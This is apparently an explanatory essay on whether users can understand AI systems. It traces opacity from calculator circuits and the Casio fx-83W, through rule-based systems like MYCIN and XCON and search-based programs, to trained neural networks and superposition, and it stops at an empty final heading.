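# Can users understand the mind of an AI system? Opacity from calculators to neural networks

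## What it means to understand a machine

In the philosophy of computing, opacity is a person's inability to know or follow the steps a system takes from input to output. Philosophers of science studied the idea closely in computer simulations, whose individual calculations nobody can read through. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to systems that screen job applications, read medical scans and answer questions in ordinary prose. Users usually cannot say how such a system reached a given answer, and often its makers cannot either. Here, the "mind" of an AI system means whatever inside the system selects its outputs, with no claim about whether it is conscious.

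Whether a user can understand an AI system's mind depends on what it means to understand a machine. A pocket calculator is a convenient first example because almost everybody believes they understand one.

### Adding 36 and 59

A pupil who adds 36 and 59 on paper starts with the right-hand column. Six and nine make fifteen, so she writes 5 and carries 1. In the next column, three, five and the carried one make nine, so the answer is 95. The method works because each column involves at most three small numbers and only the carry passes from one column to the next.

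An electronic adder follows the same plan in base two, where every digit (or bit) is 0 or 1. Each column receives a bit *a* from the first number, a bit *b* from the second, and a carry *c* from the column to its right. It produces two bits:

sum = a XOR b XOR c

carry = ab OR c(a XOR b)

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. *ab* means *a* AND *b*, which is 1 only when both are 1. OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Engineers build each of these operations as a small circuit called a gate. One column needs five gates and has only eight possible cases.

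| a | b | c | carry | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, twice the carry plus the sum equals a + b + c, which is what adding a column should give.

In base two, 36 is 100100 and 59 is 111011. Counting from the right, each of the first five columns contains a single 1, so each sums to 1 with no carry. The sixth column contains two 1s and gives 0 with a carry of 1, which becomes the seventh digit. The result is 1011111, or 64 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 95.

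To add longer numbers, an engineer connects the carry output of each adder to the carry input of the next. The eight rows of the table are then enough to show that every sum will be correct. The rightmost column starts with a carry of 0, which is correct. If the carry into a column is correct, the table shows that its sum and the carry it passes on are correct too, so every column is correct. Thirty-two chained adders accept about 18 billion billion different pairs of numbers, and nobody has to test them all. Real calculators often use a different scheme, such as storing each decimal digit in its own four bits, but the user cannot tell and has little reason to care.

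A person might know a machine's specification, its mechanism, or both. The specification states the correct output for each input, independent of how the machine computes it. In *Calculators are needlessly bad*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby (2000) specifies whole-number arithmetic in a few lines. The value of a numeral is ten times the value of everything before its last digit, plus the value of that digit, and the value of "e + t" is the value of e plus the value of t. These rules don't mention logic gates. The mechanism is how the machine computes the output, which for addition is the chain of adders.

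Most users know the specification from school and can check the calculator's answers against it, but they know nothing about the circuit, so they understand the machine in one sense and find it opaque in another. Conversely, someone could memorise the eight rows and trace every wire without noticing that the device adds. Very different mechanisms can also meet the same specification. A language model can answer 95 too, even though nobody wrote a column procedure for it.

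### Calculators that surprise their users

Thimbleby's study of the Casio fx-83W is a severe test of the claim that users know a calculator's specification. His eleven-year-old daughter's school recommended the calculator, which has 51 buttons, at least 11 modes and 159 functions. It baffled him despite his three degrees, two of them in computing.

Keying 10 + 20% on the fx-83W gives 150. On another Casio model, the SL300LC, the same keys give 12. The 12 is easy to account for, as ten plus a fifth of ten. The 150 comes from a rule in the manufacturer's guide, which Thimbleby restates as

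a + b% = 100 × (a + b) / b

so that 100 × 30 / 20 = 150. The calculator has expressed the total as a percentage of the second number, which is a reasonable thing to want occasionally and probably not what most people pressing those keys want. The guide leaves longer cases open. The keys 2 + 3 + 4% might mean 2 + 7% or 5 + 4%, and the rule gives about 129 on the first reading and 225 on the second.

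Corrected typing errors cause trouble too. On the fx-83W, a plus sign adds to the last answer only when it is the first key pressed in a calculation. If a user presses 2 and equals, then + 1 and equals, the display shows 3. But if she hits 5 by accident before the plus and deletes it at once, the display shows 1, because the deleted keystroke still counts. Simpler machines also cause errors. In *Building the future with weapons of maths construction*, the announcement of a talk, Thimbleby (2004) points out that working out 4 × −5 on almost any calculator produces −1. According to a Royal Society page on a calculator he helped to redesign, most machines require the user to key 4 × 5 and then the change-of-sign key to get −20.

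So users know the specification of arithmetic, and the calculator meets it when adding whole numbers. For percentages, the fx-83W meets a different specification, which the user never learned and the guide states only in part. A diagram of the adder would not help a person puzzled by 150, because the circuit worked correctly. She needs to know what the keys mean, and she could find out without opening the case. Thimbleby recovered several undocumented percentage rules by pressing keys and noting the results, though this took patience and he did not think working out the whole design would be worth the effort.

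Thimbleby's study analyses devices and includes no experiment on users. He lists as untested his central claim that a calculator has to behave mathematically to be easy or reliable to use. *Evaluating a Novel Calculator Interface*, by Cairns, Wali and Thimbleby, reports a later comparative evaluation of a calculator Thimbleby had designed to be closer to mathematical notation. The calculator showed promise but still had usability problems. The original study therefore establishes that a popular product can depart from a well-known specification, but Thimbleby did not measure how often this misleads people in practice.

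### The people and the systems

A user is someone who relies on a system's outputs without having built it. Developers build the system, and specialists study its internal workings, whether or not they helped build it. A person's role depends on the system, so the engineer who designed the calculator's chip is an ordinary user of her bank's credit-scoring program.

A symbolic system processes human-readable symbols using written rules or search. For example, a lending program might have the rule "refuse the loan if repayments exceed 40 per cent of income". A reader can point to the 40 per cent and say what it is for. The adder belongs with these systems because someone wrote down its rules and each wire stands for a digit or a carry.

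A sub-symbolic system, usually a neural network, turns inputs into outputs using many learned numbers, called weights, that have no individual meaning to a reader. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* uses the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, as a simple case. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose training produces weights of 0.7 and 0.9 and a threshold of 1.2. When both inputs are 1, the total is 1.6 and the output is 1. When only one input is 1, the total is below the threshold and the output is 0. The perceptron therefore computes AND, and would still do so if the first weight were 0.8. Neither weight means "both inputs must be on", and nobody wrote that rule into the system. A reader discovers it by trying all four combinations of inputs.

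### Defining opacity

Most philosophical work on opacity starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when at least one epistemically relevant element of the process is unknown to X at t. An element is relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether X is justified in accepting the result. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements.

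By the first definition, a calculator is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one. Its addition is not essentially opaque, though, because a person can learn eight rows and a wiring diagram. Humphreys was thinking of simulations that run so many calculations, so fast, that no group of people could in practice reproduce them. He dates the change to the 1940s, when Monte Carlo methods, which rely on repeated random sampling, first ran on electronic computers.

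The references to X and t matter. A blog essay, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, describes how Prony organised teams of human computers to produce large mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each worker needed to understand only her own step, and the rest could be opaque to her. A master mathematician could in principle check the whole, so the same process was opaque to the worker but not to the mathematician.

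Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys leaves unclear which elements count as relevant and what knowing them involves. His worry applies to the calculator. If the whole addition counts as one element, the user knows it, because she knows that 36 and 59 went in and 95 came out. If it is divided into thirty gate operations, five for each of the six columns, she knows none of them, but it is doubtful that every one is relevant. Durán and Formanek tried to repair the definition, and Beisbart condenses their proposal to a test: a process of justification is opaque if and only if people cannot check its correctness by hand. By this test a two-digit sum is not opaque, because people can check it in seconds with longhand.

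Beisbart finds that test too narrow. He considers a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition has the advantage of distinguishing the two calculator results, since anyone can explain why 95 came up but hardly anyone can explain 150.

A person's purpose helps determine which elements matter. Someone adding up a bill needs a correct total, while someone repairing the calculator needs to know which gate has failed. Beisbart warns that relying on people's projects in this way makes opacity depend on arbitrary interests. Writers can address this risk by specifying to whom, and for what purpose, a system is opaque.

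Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* gives three sources of opacity, or reasons a person may lack knowledge of a system. *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2022) lists them as intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Intentional opacity is secrecy, such as a firm withholding how its system works. Illiterate opacity is a lack of technical skill in the person looking. Intrinsic opacity, in a passage Creel quotes, comes from a mismatch between the high-dimensional mathematics of machine learning and human-scale reasoning. A calculator's owner may face the first two, since the chip's design is not supplied with it and she probably could not read the design anyway. She does not face the third, because the adder works in columns, as she does, and she could understand it fully with a published diagram and a short course in electronics.

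Kubyshkina and Petrolo consider an algorithm opaque to someone who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. They give the example of a face-recognition network that classes two pictures as different people when the user knows they show the same person, so she cannot justify the output. A user who enters 36 + 59 on a calculator knows what she typed and can justify the answer, 95, but lacks a justification for the procedure. If she enters 10 + 20%, she cannot justify the output either, like the user of the face-recognition network.

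### Three levels, and the test of prediction

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about the system. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. A person can have any one of these without the others.

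A user who learns that her calculator adds column by column in base two has functional transparency. Structural transparency would require knowing the gates, their connections, and any program stored on the chip. Run transparency concerns what happened in a particular calculation, such as the accidental 5 that changed a 3 into a 1, which a log of keystrokes would expose faster than any circuit diagram. Creel's example of a run-level fault comes from telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays flip stored bits and corrupt the data, an error nobody could find by reading the code.

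She also rejects speed as a source of opacity. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast for a person to follow, but one can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the logs. She attributes opacity to size and complexity instead, since checking a long enough program line by line could take more than a lifetime. The calculator supports her view, because it adds faster than anyone can watch, yet a person can easily work through its thirty gates afterwards.

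Creel quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model simulatable if a human can take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce a prediction. With the circuit diagram, a person can easily do this for 36 + 59. Creel replies that following one path from one input to one output tells a person little about the rest of the system, and that the person needs to know how the parts relate. For the adder, unlike most larger programs, the two demands coincide because the eight rows and the rule for chaining cover every path.

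Researchers who run experiments on users often use "simulatability" more loosely, to mean how well a person can predict a system's output on a new input, by whatever method. This measure is useful because researchers can score it, but it can mislead, as in the calculator example. A user who relies on the specification correctly predicts 95 without knowing anything about the circuit, but the same user fails on 10 + 20%. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a user knows the mechanism, and it may fail on inputs where the system follows a different specification from the one she has in mind.

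### Degrees of opacity and the cost of checking

Humphreys's definitions are yes-or-no conditions, though he noted in a footnote that one could also define partial opacity. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro (2020) argues that opacity comes in degrees, which vary with the agent, the time and the process. A calculator is more opaque to a pupil than to a chip designer, and it becomes less opaque to the pupil once she has worked through the table of eight rows. For a given person, the fx-83W as a whole is more opaque than its adder. San Pedro treats essential opacity as a lower bound, set by the agent's own capacities, below which no amount of study can reduce the opacity. He leaves open whether anyone can measure these degrees, and whether such a measurement could be objective.

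Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from a person's limitations at all. This view is part of the wider dispute over whether some opacity can never be removed.

*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) paraphrases Humphreys's notion of opacity in more economic terms, as a responsible decision-maker's inability to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output. On this reading the ignorance is practical, and one can model it as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the cost of surveying the steps. Schliesser allows that the opacity might instead lie in the nature of the process.

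In a simple version of the trade-off, which is not in Schliesser's text, an answer is wrong with probability *p*, acting on a wrong answer causes a loss *L*, and a check that would catch the error takes effort *C*. Checking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*. Checking 36 + 59 takes a few seconds, but hardly anybody bothers because *p* is tiny. The user leaves the circuit unexamined for the same reason. She could learn how it works, but that would take more effort than the knowledge is worth to her.

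The result changes when *C* is large and *p* is not small. Schliesser discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's remarks on AI systems that give the answer to a hard problem without the journey that led there. At the research frontier, a highly skilled person has to check such an answer, and Schliesser expects checking to become more difficult and costly as the easier problems run out. His later post, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), sets cost aside. He observes that neither end-users nor engineers can at present survey, in real time, the steps behind the output of a large language model, the kind of neural network that runs chatbots. He also thinks it far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards.

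### The thesis

Many people believe that opacity grows as systems move from calculators to programs with many written rules, and then to trained neural networks. Wood and Rebera (2026) hold a version of this belief in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They describe symbolic AI as generally transparent and allow that small trained models may be transparent too, but say that once models become large enough, it is practically impossible to understand their inner workings.

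Wood and Rebera also distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. When a system is opaque in practice, a competent person could understand it, but it has too many connections and weights to work through. When it is opaque in principle, no human can understand it, whether user or developer. They attribute both kinds of opacity to virtually every system trained on a large dataset.

From the adder to the chatbot, the systems get bigger and stop getting their rules from a programmer. One change can happen without the other. For example, the perceptron with two weights is sub-symbolic but far simpler than the fx-83W. The output can also become harder to check. A user who knows nothing about the adder can still tell that 95 is right, but she may have no specification to check a medical diagnosis or a page of legal advice against, and the mechanism that produced it is as closed to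 her as the calculator's was.

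## How rule-based systems become hard to understand

Wood and Rebera describe symbolic AI as generally transparent. Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024), in *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, call it "a completely transparent white box", meaning a system whose workings anyone can inspect. They argue that because each symbol stands for a specific concept, a person can trace the causes of a decision and reproduce it mentally, in writing or on a computer.

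This is true of the lending program's single rule about repayments and income. It is less clearly true of a program with several thousand rules, or of a short program that applies one rule billions of times. A person may be able to read every step without knowing why its author included it, how it affects the other steps, or why the steps lead to one result and not another. Kalmykov and Kalmykov concede part of this when they list barriers that have held symbolic AI back, including the vagueness of natural-language terms and the explosion in the number of possibilities a program may have to search. They propose a restricted kind of symbolic system, with rules derived from a general theory of its subject.

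### MYCIN and the missing reasons

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It had about 450 rules, which the team wrote with medical experts. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could achieve it, and then to the facts those rules required. It prompted the physician for any missing facts. Most conclusions had a certainty factor, a number that showed how strongly the evidence supported them.

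A physician could question the program in return. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes its two main commands for this, WHY and HOW. Typing WHY in reply to a question made MYCIN print the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that the rule served. Typing HOW made it print what had established a fact, either rules or the physician's own earlier answer. MYCIN could do this because it kept a "history tree" that recorded its goals and which rules had succeeded or failed.

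In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weakened. The physician typed WHY three times, and each reply moved one goal higher:

1. The answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. By rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. That would help determine whether the patient had received corticosteroids. By rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them.
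3. That would help identify the organism. By rule 543, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, and the only evidence is circumstantial, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The physician then answered the original question with "no". Rules 343 and 395 led MYCIN to conclude that the patient had not received steroids, so rule 543 failed on its fourth condition. When the physician later asked how the program had reached its conclusion about the steroids, it cited rule 395. In another consultation, a physician asked how MYCIN had established the result of a laboratory stain, and it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

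This is close to what Creel calls run transparency, and few users of any software get as much. But none of the replies explains why steroid use suggests *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body. No rule contained this explanation, so users could not get it by asking WHY, however many times they asked.

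William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, ran into the problem when he tried to teach medical students from the rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. In 1983 he published an analysis of what the rules left out. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is an edited version of that analysis. His simplest example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a patient under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule omits this explanation. A physician needs to know the reason to judge when to break the rule, since discoloured teeth matter less than an infection that might kill the child.

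Clancey found that the rules also hid the reasons behind them. A rule linking alcoholism to meningitis first requires the patient to be over 17. This condition is there to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, though it looks like a medical finding about adults. Certainty factors mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing treatment. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order the team had entered them, so a student who asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids might wrongly assume there was a medical reason.

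MYCIN performed well without this knowledge, as Clancey acknowledged, but its rules did not work when circumstances changed. When a fungal meningitis from California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had never visited the valley, the rules could not explain the infections. Physicians worked out that unusual winds had carried the organism there.

Developers can put some of the missing reasons back. Clancey described a program that took the 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis and restated their conditions as steps in the course of an infection, such as how an organism enters the body. His team also rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, but needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what the rules were for. Some reasons may never have existed in a form that could be written down, because physicians often could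 not explain rules they believed and followed. Reasons that satisfy people can also be wrong. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, but later research discredited that explanation.

Clancey helped build MYCIN, and his evidence comes from studying that one system closely. He did not measure how well physicians or students understood it. His evidence does disprove the idea that readable rules are enough for understanding, because he could read all of MYCIN's rules and still not understand why one was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in 1975 he knew every word of the tetracycline rule but could not see the reason for it. By 1993 he thought that whether a system was a "glass box" depended on how its design related to the practices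 of the people using it, and he no longer considered it a property of the system itself.

### Growth by patching

Rules with well-documented reasons can still become hard to follow if people keep adding to them. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum describes a programmer who builds a system without any general theory of how its parts fit together. When a part fails unexpectedly, the programmer patches it until the visible trouble goes away. As the system grows, its parts affect one another in ways that people can discover "only piecemeal and by experiment" (quoted on the page *Joseph Weizenbaum*, 2021). In an earlier essay, Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that modifying such a program invariably makes some of its substructures collapse.

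Those passages describe a compulsive programmer, and Weizenbaum did not think all programmers worked like that. However, he had already made a similar argument about large institutions. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) observes that teams may spend years building military and government systems, and that most of the original programmers have left by the time the systems come into use. By then, no single person or small team understands how the systems work. Organisations therefore make decisions by criteria that nobody knows explicitly and nobody can safely change, because any substantial modification is likely to break the system.

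Weizenbaum exempted some symbolic programs from this criticism. If a user thinks the algebra program Mathlab has given a wrong result, and the program has no bugs, then she disagrees with a mathematical theory, which she can look up. He thought the same of Dendral, a chemistry program. Unlike a patchwork, both programs are specified by a theory that users can consult outside the program.

His essay gives examples but no measurements. Better evidence comes from R1, later called XCON, a program that John McDermott wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation to check customers' orders and work out how to assemble the computers. It went into use in 1980 with fewer than a thousand rules. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but its developers were finding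 it harder to change.

Part of the difficulty came from how the program chose which rule to apply. At each step it looked for rules whose conditions matched the current state of the order, and if several matched, it usually chose the most specific. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive in any free slot, and a developer adds another for disk drives in a particular cabinet. The new rule takes precedence in that cabinet, so the old rule stops applying there even though nobody has edited it. To be sure a new rule is harmless, a developer must consider how it interacts with the others. MYCIN's 450 rules form about 100,000 pairs, and XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but the rules don't show which ones do.

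Digital responded by rewriting the system in a new language called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), in which developers had to organise rules by the job each did in solving the problem. Clancey had recommended much the same for MYCIN.

The philosopher Julian Newman blames this kind of opacity on bad engineering. In a 2015 paper on computer simulations, he wrote that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because its modular structure helps people find errors, correct them and add new components. A module is a part with a defined job that affects the rest of the program only through stated inputs and outputs. Each adder in the calculator is a module, since it affects the next column only through the carry.

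Durán and Formanek (2018) quote Newman's claim in *Grounds for Trust* and reject it. They reply that good engineering produces its own opacity, because modules are designed to hide details from the programmers who use them. A programmer can sort a list with a ready-made module without knowing how it sorts or what happens in the hardware. They also cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that nobody could test every path through a large program in any human timescale. A program with just thirty independent yes-or-no choices has more than a billion paths.

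A system can have a huge number of paths and still not be opaque, as the adder showed. A programmer can usually open a module to see what it hides. Newman therefore seems right about programs whose parts have exact specifications and interact only through stated channels. XCON's rules did not meet that condition, because any rule might pre-empt another.

A system may also be hard to understand even when its code is well structured. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg (1980) argues that structured programming makes programs easier to understand, but not the process of designing a system. That process includes deciding which problem to solve, and a well-structured program may solve a different problem from the one its users have. Like Humphreys, she argues that the difficulty depends on the person, since an airline reservation system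 can be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who try to modify it.

### Searching too many possibilities

A short, well-organised program can still produce results that nobody can explain if it reaches them by search. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If there are four counters and the first player takes two, her opponent takes the other two and wins. If she takes one, her opponent must leave one or two of the remaining three, and she takes the rest and wins. She should therefore take one.

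There are only five ways to play this game from start to finish, and a person can check them all. With ten counters there are 89, with thirty there are 1,346,269, and with fifty there are more than 20 billion. A program could search them all and correctly find that the first player should take two of the fifty counters, but a printout of the search would be useless as an explanation.

There is a much shorter explanation. A player who leaves a multiple of three counters can always win. If her opponent takes one, she takes two, and if her opponent takes two, she takes one, so each round removes three counters until none remain. From fifty, she can take two to leave 48. Anyone who learns this rule can play perfectly and explain every move without looking at the search.

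Nobody has found such a rule for chess. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 possible replies, which makes 400 sequences. After two moves each, there are 197,281. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, used a formula built by its developers to score positions at the end of its search, then worked back to find the move that gave the best result against the strongest replies. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person reading one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than 1,100 years to read that many.

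A lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* uses Deep Blue to illustrate Weizenbaum's argument: a person may know how the program works but not why it made a particular move against Kasparov. In one sense, the reason is that the move had the best score. A grandmaster might also point to an exposed king or a weak pawn, but that explanation is a reconstruction and may have nothing to do with the small difference in score that decided between two moves. The scoring formula and the shortcuts that programs use to avoid searching every line are machine heuristics, written by people.

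Endgame tables do not depend on such heuristics. A program makes one by listing every position with a given set of pieces and marking those that are checkmate. It then works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, in two, and so on. The method takes only a few sentences to describe, and the finished table gives a perfect move in every position. One table for seven pieces contains a forced win that takes 549 moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé, looking at an earlier win of 243 moves, judged the moves beyond comprehension and thought a grandmaster would play such endings no better than a beginner. A player can confirm that each move brings checkmate closer by looking up the next position. But experts have no rule like the one about multiples of three, which would let them see why a move works and find the next one themselves, though they may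 yet find one for some endings.

Mathematicians have had the same difficulty with proofs. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to determine whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour those 7,825 numbers, and the program ruled out all of these colourings in large groups by logical deduction.

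The resulting proof took up about 200 terabytes. Each step is elementary, and a separate program checked them all, so mathematicians have good grounds to accept the result. The proof is opaque to any human by Durán and Formanek's standard, because nobody could survey all its steps. It also gives no general reason why the limit falls at 7,825, though someone may find a shorter proof that does.

### Conditions that make no difference

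People can misunderstand why a system gave an answer even when the system is small enough to read in a few seconds. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or the final output. Suppose a lending program first checks whether the applicant has a guarantor and approves the loan if she does. If she doesn't, it approves the loan only if her income is above 40,000.

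Suppose a program approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor or an income above 40,000, and it checks for a guarantor first. An applicant with no guarantor and an income of 50,000 gets the loan. The path to approval contains two conditions, "no guarantor" and "income above 40,000", but the first is irrelevant, since the program would also have approved her with a guarantor. Checking income first would cause the same problem for an applicant with a low income and a guarantor, because her low income would be listed among the grounds for approval. If the program checked ten alternative grounds in turn, the path for someone who qualified only on the last would contain ten conditions, nine of which made no difference.

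Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva proved in 2020 that a path through a decision tree can contain arbitrarily more conditions than are needed to guarantee the output. They also examined trees that standard software had learned from public datasets and found redundant conditions in most cases. Developers can remove these conditions with an efficient method the researchers provided, but a user who only reads the path will not know which ones to ignore. Any explanation that replays the steps a program took can have the same problem.

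### Finding and changing a single rule

Developers of symbolic systems have one large advantage over people who work with trained networks because they can usually find the rule behind a conclusion and change it. Scott and colleagues explain how MYCIN located every rule that could identify an organism as *Neisseria*. The team wrote its rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template showing what belonged in each position. The program searched the rules that drew conclusions about an organism's identity for those with *Neisseria* in the value position. One was rule 009: if an organism is gram-negative and round, it is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8.

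A developer who thinks 0.8 is too high can replace it with 0.6, and she knows that this changes how strongly those two observations count towards that diagnosis. The perceptron's weight of 0.7 is just as easy to edit, but it has no such meaning on its own. After changing the rule, she would still have to rerun old cases to see whether anything else was affected, and she would need some basis for preferring 0.6. MYCIN's rule for interpreting protein levels in spinal fluid contained a table of such numbers, and Clancey thought that a physician new to the system could hardly modify the rule without first learning why the existing numbers were correct.

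## Why trained networks are harder to understand

Developers of a rule-based program can usually find the rule behind a conclusion because somebody wrote it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with programming a machine to do a calculation, where people aim for a clear mental picture of its state at each moment.

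Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that even its developers cannot read those strategies. Size is part of the reason, but some of the difficulty appears even in a network with two weights.

### Weights that nobody wrote

A developer chooses how many units a network has and how they connect, but nobody specifies what any particular weight should be. The weights usually start out random. A training program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output (the loss), and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this over a great many examples. For a language model, the example is a piece of text and the output is a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word).

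Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *w*₁ and then by a weight *w*₂, and should output 1 when the input is 1. If the loss is (1 − *w*₁*w*₂)², the usual training method, gradient descent, makes these changes at each step:

new *w*₁ = *w*₁ + 2ε(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)*w*₂

new *w*₂ = *w*₂ + 2ε(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)*w*₁

Here ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. With ε = 0.1 and starting weights of 0.5 and 1, the network at first outputs 0.5. One step changes the weights to 0.6 and 1.05, and they eventually settle near 0.84 and 1.20. If the weights start at 0.25 and 2, the first output is also 0.5, but they settle near 0.49 and 2.03. Both final pairs of weights give the right output, as does any pair whose product is 1.

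Someone chose the 40 per cent limit in the lending program, but the second network contains 0.49 because of where its training began. A reader cannot tell what that weight contributes without knowing the network's other weight. GPT-J, a language model that researchers often study because it is fairly small, has about six billion weights.

### Concepts that share units

A person might look at the network's units instead of its weights. Each unit, or neuron, combines its inputs into a number, called its activity, and passes that number on. If one unit were active only for text about rain and another only for text about money, a person could label them and use the labels to follow the computation.

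Networks often spread a concept over many units, which researchers call a distributed representation. Suppose rain sets two units to 0.7 and 0.7, and money sets them to 0.7 and −0.7. Neither unit alone stands for either concept, but a specialist can still tell the concepts apart, because the sum of the two values tracks rain and the difference tracks money.

This stops working when a network represents more concepts than it has units, which is called superposition. Suppose the same two units must also represent music. On a graph with the activity of unit 1 on the horizontal axis and that of unit 2 on the vertical axis, one can draw the three concepts as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To read how strongly a concept is present, one measures how far the combined activity extends along its arrow.

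| Present in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rain reading | Money reading | Music reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Money | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Rain and money | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a positive reading counts as "present", the first four rows are correct. But when all three concepts appear together, they cancel out, and the units look the same as when none is present. A strong concept can also make a faint one read as absent. With rain at full strength and money at 0.4, the reading for money is −0.1.

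These failures matter little if the concepts seldom occur together. If each appears independently in one text in a hundred, all three appear together in one text in a million. Training can therefore lead a network to represent more concepts than it has units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two units. When the features were rare enough, the networks arranged them like the points of a pentagon.

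Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that single neurons in language models usually perform several seemingly unrelated functions, probably partly because of superposition. They therefore label "features" instead of neurons. Features are patterns they extract with a second network trained to imitate the first. They used 30 million features for the model they studied.

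### Descriptions below the level of concepts

Even a complete list of features might not provide rules like MYCIN's. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that a network's exact laws relate the activities of its units, which lie below the level of the concepts people use. Rules stated in those concepts, such as "if the resistance goes up, the current goes down", may be good approximations, but only the lower level explains their exceptions. He compared the two levels to quantum and Newtonian mechanics.

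His example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit. When the questions were consistent and the network had unlimited time to settle, its answers agreed with the laws of circuits, although no unit or weight contained those laws. With contradictory questions or too little time, its answers got worse gradually. Describing the network as applying Ohm's law would therefore be accurate only under ideal conditions.

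The eight-row table for the calculator's adder is also an approximation, because the adder's gates consist of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. But engineers design the transistors to keep each voltage close to one of two values, so exceptions to the table are very rare. Training, by contrast, requires only that a network's outputs have a low loss. It may produce parts that behave almost exactly like rules, or parts that do so only some of the time, and people have to examine the network to find out which.

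### Why training is hard to follow

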